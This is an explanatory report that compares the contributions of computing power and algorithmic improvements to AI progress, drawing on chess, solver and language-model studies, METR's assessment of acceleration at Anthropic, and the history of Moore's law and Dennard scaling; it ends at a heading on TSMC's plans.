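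Another way to compare programs is to slow the better one down until the two play equally well. Stockfish 13 matched Rebel while examining about 20,000 positions per move, compared with Rebel's 16 million. Stockfish therefore needed 800 times fewer positions, a bigger gain than the 200-fold improvement in the computer.

An earlier experiment did the reverse, simulating newer software on older hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes 10,000 simulated matches in which Stockfish 8, an earlier version, searched fewer and fewer positions to imitate slower machines. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 would have had a rating of about 3,000 on a home computer from 1997, the year Deep Blue needed 480 special chips to beat Kasparov. On a 1994 PC, it would have played at Kasparov's level. The simulation didn't reduce the memory available to the program,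 so it may somewhat overstate how well Stockfish 8 would have played on the old machines.

But nobody could have written Stockfish in 1994. Its developers used modern computers to test their changes in enormous numbers of games and to train the small neural network that Stockfish 13 uses to evaluate positions. A swap experiment counts the computing a finished program uses but not the computing used to develop it, so it understates what faster machines contributed.

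### Two decades of optimisation software

The longest-running measurements come from optimisation, a field related to AI. A linear program can find, for example, the cheapest mix of foods that meets a set of nutritional requirements. In a mixed-integer program, some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to buy, which brings back the combinatorial explosion.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers from around 2001 with those from 2020 on the same modern computer. It measured the speedup from hardware separately, by timing the same old code on an old machine and a new one.

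| | Faster hardware | Better algorithms | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | about 20 times | about 9 times | about 180 times |
| Mixed-integer programs | about 20 times | about 50 times | about 1,000 times |

These averages cover only the problems that both generations could solve. Of the 240 mixed-integer problems in the main collection, 149 remained unsolved after every old solver had run for 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve those problems. Only 14 problems took the old software between two and 24 hours, so a computer 12 times as fast would have brought just those 14 within a two-hour limit.

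Other estimates are far higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a speedup of 780,000 times from better mixed-integer software between 1991 and 2015, excluding hardware gains. Slides from Gurobi (2015), which sells solvers, give solution times for one production-planning problem on a single computer: 29.8 days with 1988 software, 1.5 hours with 1997 software and 59 seconds with 2003 software. Gurobi could have chosen a flattering example, and Hernandez and Brown point out that its head also designed a well-known solver benchmark. One of Koch's co-authors works for a rival solver company, and the paper acknowledges that developers tune their products to the standard test problems. But even Koch's cautious figure of 50 is larger than the gain from hardware.

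Some of the improvement came from old ideas that nobody had known how to use, which makes old and new hard to separate. Ralph Gomory invented "cuts", a way of ruling out fractional answers, in 1958, but for decades most specialists thought they had no practical value. In the 1990s researchers found that adding many cuts at once and combining them with a search worked well.

### Improvements that disappeared

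Newer methods did better in all these tests, but some re-tests have found no improvement. A 2020 article in Science collected several of these re-tests. Davis Blalock of MIT and colleagues examined 81 methods for pruning neural networks, which means removing unneeded connections, and found no clear evidence of progress over ten years. A study of search-engine methods concluded that the best results dated from 2009.

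In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) studied how networks learn to judge similarity, for example to find other pictures of the same kind of bird. Researchers had published a series of formulas to guide this learning, often claiming to double the accuracy of a formula from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues tested every formula with the same network and the same careful tuning. The table shows how often the closest match was correct.

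| | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 51% | 47% | 51% |
| 2006 formula | 68% | 82% | 73% |
| Best formula from 2016–2019 | 68% | 86% | 76% |

The large gains had come from unfair comparisons. Some authors used a better network with their new formula than with its rivals. Many chose their settings by checking the test answers, and most copied low scores for the 2006 formula from earlier papers instead of running it properly themselves.

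Research on recommendation systems, which suggest films or products, had a similar problem. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues tried to reproduce 26 papers on neural networks for this task, all from leading conferences, and succeeded with 12. Once tuned, simpler methods beat 11 of the 12. In eight cases, long-known techniques were enough, such as recommending what people with similar tastes had liked.

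These habits persist. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 69 studies that proposed improvements to SMOTE, a popular technique for creating artificial examples of rare cases. In 68 of them, the authors ranked their own method best. The other was the only study whose authors had registered their plan in advance, and they found no advantage over simple methods. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 67.1% of papers on networks of linked data gave at least one method a significantly worse score than someone had already published for it.

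### How much progress was illusory?

The findings in *Science* don't support the broad claim that people overrate AI, although Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* used them as part of its case for that claim. Musgrave and colleagues tested the 2006 formula inside a network designed in 2015 and already trained on ImageNet. They found that one component had barely improved, while the network around it had improved a great deal. They also call the effect of convolutional networks on computer vision dramatic.

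The "older methods" in these re-tests are often quite recent. Wen and colleagues compared ten newer training methods with AdamW, which dates from 2017. Inventors had claimed that their methods were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but some had compared them with a badly tuned version. Changing one setting in a widely used recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast. No newer method was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to 1.1 times for the largest networks in the study, which had 1.2 billion parameters. The improvement is still real, and *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that some methods beat a well-tuned AdamW, though others never did.

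Researchers also tend to run re-tests in fields where they already suspect a problem. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a wider sample of 36 neural-network studies from Nature, Science and Cell journals and their sister titles, across eight sciences. They asked Claude Opus 5 to write a simple program to compete with each network. Its programs matched or beat the published network in 12 studies and fell short in the other 24. A typical program achieved 95.5% of the published network's advantage over a trivial guess. Many scientists had evidently used a more elaborate method than they needed. But most of the simple programs used modern statistical methods rather than 1960s ones, and some were small neural networks.

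Progress has therefore been uneven. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also observes that some fields stagnate while others improve quickly. Weak comparisons are a good reason to distrust the gain claimed in any single paper, but they cast little doubt on ideas that have survived many independent tests, such as the transformer. Researchers have measured its advantage over the LSTM under controlled conditions.

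### Is "old ideas, new machines" accurate?

The phrase "1960s ideas on faster computers" fairly describes AI's foundations. By 1967 researchers had weighted sums, learning from errors, networks with several layers and the mathematics behind backpropagation. LeCun traces deep learning to the electronic networks of the 1950s.

Running 1960s ideas on faster computers does not explain the progress since then. If it did, algorithmic efficiency would have stayed close to 1, but better software alone made mixed-integer solvers about 50 times as fast in twenty years and cut the number of positions a chess program needs to examine by a factor of 800 in about twenty-five. A single-layer perceptron cannot learn XOR however long it runs. Someone in 1967 with a 2026 data centre would still have had to invent either the LSTM or attention, as well as dropout and reinforcement learning on reasoning, and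 to discover that backpropagation could train deep networks on real tasks.

But the swap experiments mostly tested chess and logic programs, and neural networks probably depend more on computing power. Many newer ideas are also useful only on newer machines. The shortcut connections that let a transformer have a hundred layers would have done little for LeCun's digit reader, which had four.

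## How much recent progress came from computing power and how much from algorithms?

The contests between old and new software required old computers or a way of imitating them. Old and new language models are easier to compare because a researcher can choose how many operations to use for training. The researcher can train an old design and a new one with several different amounts of compute and measure how well each performs.

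### Reading a gain off two curves

Researchers score language models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. At each point in a test passage, the model calculates a probability for every word that could come next. If it gave the actual next word a probability of p, the loss on that word is −ln p, and the model's overall loss is the average over the passage. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1% would have a loss of 4.6, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of 0.

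No model can reach 0, since a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. The avoidable part of the loss shrinks as training compute grows, and it does so regularly enough for researchers to write a formula for it, called a scaling law:

**L = E + A / C^α**

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid. Researchers fit the constants A and α to their results. The formula is a power law because it raises C to a power, and the exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. If α is 0.093, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

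*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, fitted this formula to a modern transformer and to an LSTM, the older kind of network that reads one word at a time. With E set to 1.9, the avoidable loss was:

- transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093
- LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

A transformer trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP therefore has an avoidable loss of 2.80. To find how much compute an LSTM needs for the same result, we solve 39.7 / C^0.067 = 2.80, which gives C = (39.7 / 2.80)^(1/0.067), or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is 15 times as much, so the compute-equivalent gain is 15. The same calculation for larger transformers gives:

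| Transformer's training compute | Avoidable loss | LSTM compute for the same loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.83 | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 91 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.19 | 5.4 × 10²² FLOP | 540 |

On a graph with logarithmic axes, each design's avoidable loss is a straight line, and the gain is the horizontal distance between the lines. The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement because its line is steeper, and its advantage grows about sixfold with each 100-fold increase in compute. If the exponents were equal, the lines would be parallel and the gain would be the same in every row.

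### Two early measurements

Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute was needed to match the accuracy that an image-recognition network called AlexNet reached in 2012. By 2019, researchers could train a network to that accuracy with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law, with one doubling every two years, gives only about 11-fold over the same seven years. (The 25-fold saving in Hernandez and Brown's estimate of effective compute covered the years up to 2018.)

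*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to results from hundreds of language models, relating performance to model size, the amount of training text and the date. It attributed to better algorithms any improvement that size and text could not explain. The paper concluded that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the compute used in training rose about ten-million-fold. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grew by 7 orders of magnitude from added compute and 4.3 from better algorithms, making the algorithms' share about 38%.

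That percentage is much less certain than it looks. The formula wrongly treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the effects of compute and methods on their models' performance are hard to separate statistically. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

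### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for inventions that could account for a 22,000-fold saving in compute. In an ablation experiment, they took a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

The experiments compared older and newer versions of the formula for each node's response, the method for tracking word order, the rescaling that keeps the network's numbers in a manageable range, the schedule for shrinking the adjustments to the network during training, and the optimiser, which decides how large each adjustment should be. Most of the newer versions cut the compute needed by less than half, and the common schedules were almost equally good. Together, the changes accounted for a less than 10-fold gain in efficiency.

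The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a combined gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Two changes may each halve the compute when used alone, but if they prevent the same wasted steps, using both saves little more than using one. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers therefore tends to overstate total progress, even if every paper made a fair comparison.

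Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies for three improvements they could not easily test. Mixture-of-experts designs, which run only some parts of the network for each word, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 2. Better training data cut it by a factor of up to about 3, and better ways of splitting text into pieces by about 1.6. Multiplying these factors by 7.9 gives 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

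### Two changes that mattered more at larger scales

The small size of the test models could explain the missing factor. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained three designs in a range of sizes: the modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four older parts, and the LSTM. The two transformers had almost the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089, so the newer parts saved a similar share of the compute at every size. Changing the optimiser also had little effect on the exponent.

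The LSTM's exponent was much lower, at 0.067. The LSTM was not far behind the transformer at the loss used for the 7.9-fold comparison, but at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much compute. Extending the curves to the amounts of compute used in 2017 gives a 77-fold gain from switching to the transformer. The statistical study's estimate for the same change was 60-fold, and another estimate, for runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP, was 20- to 50-fold, so the extrapolation looks reasonable up to 2017 levels of compute.

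The other scale-dependent change was a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute would use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that it was better to increase both by about the same factor, or about ten times each for the same increase in compute. They named the model they built this way Chinchilla.

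Kaplan's rule was based partly on experiments with small models, and it worked well for them. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, switching to the Chinchilla rule cuts the computing power needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³. The small savings at small scale may explain why nobody corrected the mistake for two years. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake made little difference until training runs became enormous, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

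Gundlach and colleagues then estimated the total gain over an LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
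| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the explained gains. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data or many small improvements might fill the gap, or the extrapolation might be slightly wrong.

### How far can the curves be extended?

The largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters. By the usual rule for counting operations, training it took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 65,000 times less than the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The LSTM results have to be extrapolated even further, because an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a transformer trained at the 2023 level. Nobody has trained an LSTM on anything like that scale.

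When the curves are extended this far, a small error in an exponent greatly changes the estimated gain. The exponents of the transformer and the LSTM differ by only 0.026. If Gundlach and colleagues make that difference 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves matched to their measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI reported that an earlier version of their study gave more than 20,000-fold, although that version extended the curves to 10²³ FLOP.

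The formulas fit the measured points very closely, so the main uncertainty is that the lines might not stay straight beyond them. Researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers, and nobody has put the same effort into large LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. Similarly, specialists long believed that an old optimiser called SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

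The findings for small models, which matter to anyone with a small budget, are therefore more reliable than the 3,360-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years. Companies with the largest computers gained far more from the same published ideas.

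Scale dependence also makes the rate of algorithmic progress ambiguous. Suppose a company adds mixture-of-experts to a transformer and then changes nothing for years except the amount of compute, which grows at the usual rate. The model's algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Both measurements are correct, so a study that uses an old method as its reference can report rapid progress even in years when nobody invents a new algorithm.

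### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

Most estimates of algorithmic progress from 2025 and 2026 lie between about threefold and 60-fold a year. Part of the spread is statistical noise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 test scores for 179 models into one scale of ability and estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold a year, depending on the method of calculation.

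The highest well-known estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* put the rate at roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At the other extreme, Byrnes guessed that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the transformer and a good choice of settings, have produced a gain of less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

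These estimates cover different things:

| What the estimate covers | Saving per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the core learning method since 2018 | about 1.3-fold | Byrnes |
| Known changes since the LSTM, at the scale of notable models | 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Original training on text | about 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| Mostly original training, judged by many tests | 6- to 20-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 |
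| All training, including later stages and better data | about 10-fold | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI |
| Catching up with abilities that another model already has | 16- to 60-fold | MIRI |

Ho thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, so his estimate is compatible with most of the others.

Estimates differ in whether they include post-training, the stages that follow the original training on text. Ho has estimated that the first reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a 10-fold increase in the original training compute would have. A study of text prediction does not measure any of this gain. Reasoning models also use more computing every time they answer a question, which offsets part of the reduction in training compute.

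MIRI's figure measures how quickly others can catch up. For each level of ability, MIRI fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, to measure how fast the requirement falls. The first company to reach a level has often used far more compute than necessary. One reader of the *Catch-Up* post objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people think the developers of these two models used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Removing both models lowered the estimate from about 58-fold to 44-fold a year, a smaller drop than the reader expected.

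This kind of measurement can be very inaccurate when the two models were released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for the same performance fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Distillation also makes catching up seem to require little compute. A developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, which is easier than learning everything from raw text. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of a larger model, BERT, with only 3% of the training compute. This apparent reduction of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist first. With that included, the total is slightly higher than for BERT alone. Distillation reduces the compute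 needed to copy an existing ability, but it does not show that anyone could have reached that ability for the first time with so little.

Better data is harder to classify as either computing power or algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, have broadly similar designs. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient, a gain that is hard to attribute to its architecture. Companies now filter their training text carefully, pay experts to write examples and use other models to produce more. These improvements may be the largest part of algorithmic progress if "algorithms" means everything except the number of operations, but they don't count if it means only the learning method.

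Byrnes illustrates the problem with nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small language model. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Karpathy matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests one way to divide it up:

- cheaper hardware: 6-fold
- a better learning method: 5-fold
- software that makes fuller use of the chips: 2.5-fold
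- better training data: 8-fold

The four factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them as a plausible story and did not measure them separately. He describes himself as far from an expert. Even so, the example shows how people could make very different claims about the same saving in the same model. Someone who counted only the learning method would report a 5-fold improvement, while someone who included data and software would report a 100-fold improvement.

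Companies' own figures may count some gains twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods gave about a 4-fold gain a year. Over seven years, that would be a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects that it includes work needed just to keep larger computers running efficiently. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' top speed, then buys more chips, and the connections between them become a bottleneck that cuts use to 40%. Its engineers rewrite the software and get back to 60%. This makes the machine 1.5 times as productive, but an outsider who estimates training compute from the number of chips and a 60% rate of use has already counted that gain as hardware, so multiplying that estimate by the company's figure for better methods would count it again.

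### Twice the pace at Anthropic

All these estimates rely on public information, which is sparse for the most advanced models. Between August and October 2026, METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. They wanted to know whether the company's progress had sped up and whether AI was the reason.

They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 15 points a year for its models, according to the data site Globaia. After October 2025 they rose by about 29 points a year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own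 development?* quotes METR's statistical estimate of the speedup as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup in AI progress. Compute was still growing, but no faster than before. METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for 80% of the speedup by October 2026, mainly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet make very important contributions on its own to the central parts of model training.

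The evidence is hard to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, broadly agreed with the report, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He wrote that AI was making the company's research faster, but that the size of the effect was hard to determine.

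Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this very little weight because they answered quickly in informal polls, and a person who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR raised about its own result. The index relies on easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Including other companies' models in the trend also reduces the speedup from 1.9 to 1.4 times. The lower figure is better if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and then caught up, but it is too low if rivals had tuned their earlier models to these tests.

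Another explanation for the timing, and perhaps the simplest, is that OpenAI and Anthropic each gained once from large-scale training in reasoning, and Anthropic did so later. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had already almost doubled its pace once, around the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates that change to April 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that this earlier speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when the pace of their progress also roughly doubled.

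METR thought that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025, so the two explanations are partly compatible. METR also saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not, but because of the redactions, no one else can judge how strong it was. In both explanations, a company's progress doubled while its training compute kept growing at the same rate. This is good evidence that methods and data can matter a great deal even over a single year.

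### Why the credit cannot be divided cleanly

Dividing the credit between computing power and algorithms is partly arbitrary, because the share of compute that some improvements save depends on scale. Better measurements alone would not remove this problem. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the transformer illustrate it. The table gives the effective compute of four training runs, with the small LSTM set to 1.

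| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1 | 15 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 10,000 | 5.4 million |

The share of progress credited to algorithms depends on whether the design or the compute changes first. If the field moves from the small LSTM to the large transformer by changing the design first, the new design gets credit for a 15-fold gain and the extra compute for the other 360,000-fold. If it adds the compute first, compute gets credit for 10,000-fold and the new design for 540-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms supply 18% of the gain in the first case and 41% in the second. Both sequences have the same start and finish, and the measurements give no reason to prefer either. Software and hardware also interacted in the contest between old and new SAT solvers, where changing both gained far more than the two separate changes added together.

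Better methods also give people a reason to buy more compute. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, according to the fitted curves. A company that had only LSTMs would have had much less reason to pay for a huge training run. The transformer's invention therefore contributed to some of the later growth in compute, although every calculation here counts that growth as hardware and spending.

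Compute, in turn, helps people find better methods. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the original training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An idea can also look bad at small scale but work at large scale, and a laboratory that can run only small experiments would reject it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which researchers produce new algorithms by running experiments, and faster growth in compute leads directly to faster growth in ideas. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is open to dispute.

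AI assistance also links computing power to algorithmic progress. According to Globaia, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal research platform in August 2026. They run on many chips, but the operations they use are not part of any model's training compute. If one of them helps find a more efficient way to train the next model, a study of that model will record the saving as algorithmic progress.

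## How does shrinking transistors speed up computers, and when did it slow?

Extra computing power produced a large part of AI's recent progress, whatever its exact share. For decades, computers became more powerful mainly because manufacturers made transistors smaller. Smaller transistors cost less, switch faster and use less electricity, and until about 2005 each new generation of chips brought all three benefits.

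### How a transistor switches

A transistor on a chip controls the current between two small regions of silicon, the source and the drain. A strip of silicon between them, called the channel, normally has too few mobile electrons to carry much current. A piece of metal called the gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. A positive voltage on the gate pulls electrons into the channel, and current flows. When the voltage is removed, those electrons leave the channel and the transistor turns off.

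That describes an n-type transistor. A p-type transistor does the opposite and switches off when the gate voltage is high. Designers use the two types together. The simplest pair, an inverter, outputs 1 when its input is 0, and 0 when its input is 1.

The output of one transistor usually feeds the gates of others. Each gate has to fill with electric charge before it can switch, which takes time and energy:

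switching time ≈ C × V / I

energy per on-off cycle ≈ C × V²

C is the capacitance, the charge the gate holds per volt. V is the voltage, and I is the current that fills the gate. A smaller gate holds less charge, so it fills sooner and uses less energy. Electrons also travel a shorter distance, as VnEconomy's *TSMC sẵn sàng sản xuất chip A16 từ cuối năm nay* (2026) points out.

### Moore's law

Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, but it also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the whole chip. In 1965 the best number was about 50. It had been doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason for the doubling to stop for at least ten years,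 which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He expected the cost per component to fall by 90% by 1970.

The evidence was thin. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew the line through just five points, covering 1959 to 1964. But the forecast turned out well. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that the number of components had roughly doubled every year since 1959, and worked out why:

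| Source of the increase, 1959–1975 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 |
| Finer lines, so smaller components | about 32 |
| Cleverer circuits and devices, with less wasted space | about 100 |
| All together | about 65,000 |

Shrinking was therefore only part of the early progress. Clever design had contributed more, but Moore expected it to add at most another factor of four because the latest memory chips had so little wasted space left. Larger chips and finer lines alone had given a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling about every 21 months. Moore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s, and this revised prediction is what people now call Moore's law.

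### Dennard's rules

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, but it doesn't explain why a crowded chip stays cool enough to work. Moore noted in 1965 that a smaller circuit could run faster for the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out exact rules for this in 1974.

Suppose a manufacturer divides every dimension of a transistor by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator, and divides the voltage by k as well. The electric field inside the transistor stays the same, because the voltage and the distances have fallen together, so the transistor behaves as it did before. The rest follows from the formulas for switching:

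- The gate's capacitance is proportional to its area (÷ k²) divided by the thickness of the insulator (÷ k), so it falls by k.
- The current also falls by k.
- The switching time, C × V / I, changes by (1/k × 1/k) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k, so the transistor is k times as fast.
- The power it uses, V × I, changes by 1/k × 1/k = 1/k².
- Each transistor takes up 1/k² of the old area, so k² times as many fit in the same space.

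The last two changes cancel out. With k² times as many transistors, each using 1/k² of the power, the power per unit of area stays constant. A typical shrink had k = 1.4, because 1.4² is about 2 and one such step doubles the number of transistors:

| | Rule | k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × k² | 1.96 times |
| Speed of each transistor | × k | 1.4 times |
| Power per transistor | ÷ k² | 0.51 times |
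| Power per unit of area | unchanged | 1 |
| Switching operations per second, per unit of area | × k³ | 2.7 times |

A chip of the same size could therefore do 2.7 times as much work without getting hotter. Critchlow's *MOSFET Scaling*, a history of these rules from 1970 to 1998, calls the resulting improvements in speed and energy use profound.

### Why the rules failed around 2005

Dennard's rules work only if the voltage keeps falling, and leakage stopped it from falling. A transistor switches on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a little current still leaks through because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the channel. If a designer lowers the operating voltage, the threshold has to fall too, or the transistor will carry too little current and become slow. But leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In an ideal transistor at room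 temperature, lowering the threshold by 0.06 volts increases leakage tenfold. Dividing a threshold of 0.4 volts by 1.4 lowers it by 0.114 volts, which increases leakage about 80-fold.

Leakage was too small to matter when voltages were high, but by the early 2000s it was a large part of a chip's power consumption. The insulator under the gate had become only a few atoms thick, so electrons leaked through it too. Chips had gone from 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1.2 volts by then, but twenty years later they still needed about 0.7 volts.

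Designers could go on shrinking transistors, but at a nearly constant voltage each shrink made chips hotter. The power a transistor uses when switching is roughly C × V² × clock speed, so if only C falls, the rules for k = 1.4 become:

| | Dennard's rules | Same voltage, same clock | Same voltage, clock 1.4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1 |
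| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1.4 | 1.96 |

Raising the clock speed as before would have doubled the heat from every square millimetre with each generation, so clock speeds levelled off. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz (3.8 billion cycles a second) in 2004. Ten more shrinks under Dennard's rules would have raised that to about 110 GHz, but the fastest desktop processors of the mid-2020s peaked at around 6 GHz.

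Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. A slower core can run at a lower voltage. Cutting a core's speed and voltage by 20% each reduces its power to 0.8³, or about half, of what it was, so two slower cores use about as much power as one fast core and together do 1.6 times as much work.

The gain depends on whether the work can be divided. If half of a program has to run one step after another, those two cores finish it only about 6% sooner than the single fast core. This problem affects neural networks much less, because the thousands of multiplications in a layer don't depend on one another. The end of Dennard scaling therefore hurt ordinary software more than it hurt AI.

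The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard's rules, because chips with ever more transistors would have melted. That is convincing for the years before 2005, but transistor counts have kept growing since then without the rules, because designers held clock speeds down, switched off idle parts of the chip and improved the cooling.

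### The rising cost of each step

Keeping Moore's law going has taken more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the number of researchers working on chips with the growth in chip density. They found that doubling the density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the study found that researchers' productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, which would halve it about every ten years, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

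Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds it odd to treat steady doubling as the normal case. After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much as the first did, and it would be surprising if that took no extra effort. This is a fair objection to the claim that researchers have become less productive, but it makes little difference to a forecast of computing power, because effective compute depends on the factor by which chips improve. If each doubling takes more researchers than the last, the pace can continue only as long as the industry keeps hiring.

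Equipment has become more expensive too. Manufacturers print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The newest machines can print finer patterns but cost about $400 million each, roughly double the price of the older ones, The Standard reported in April 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for NVIDIA, Apple and Google, plans to use the older machines for all the new processes it announced that month.

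### TSMC's plans to 2029

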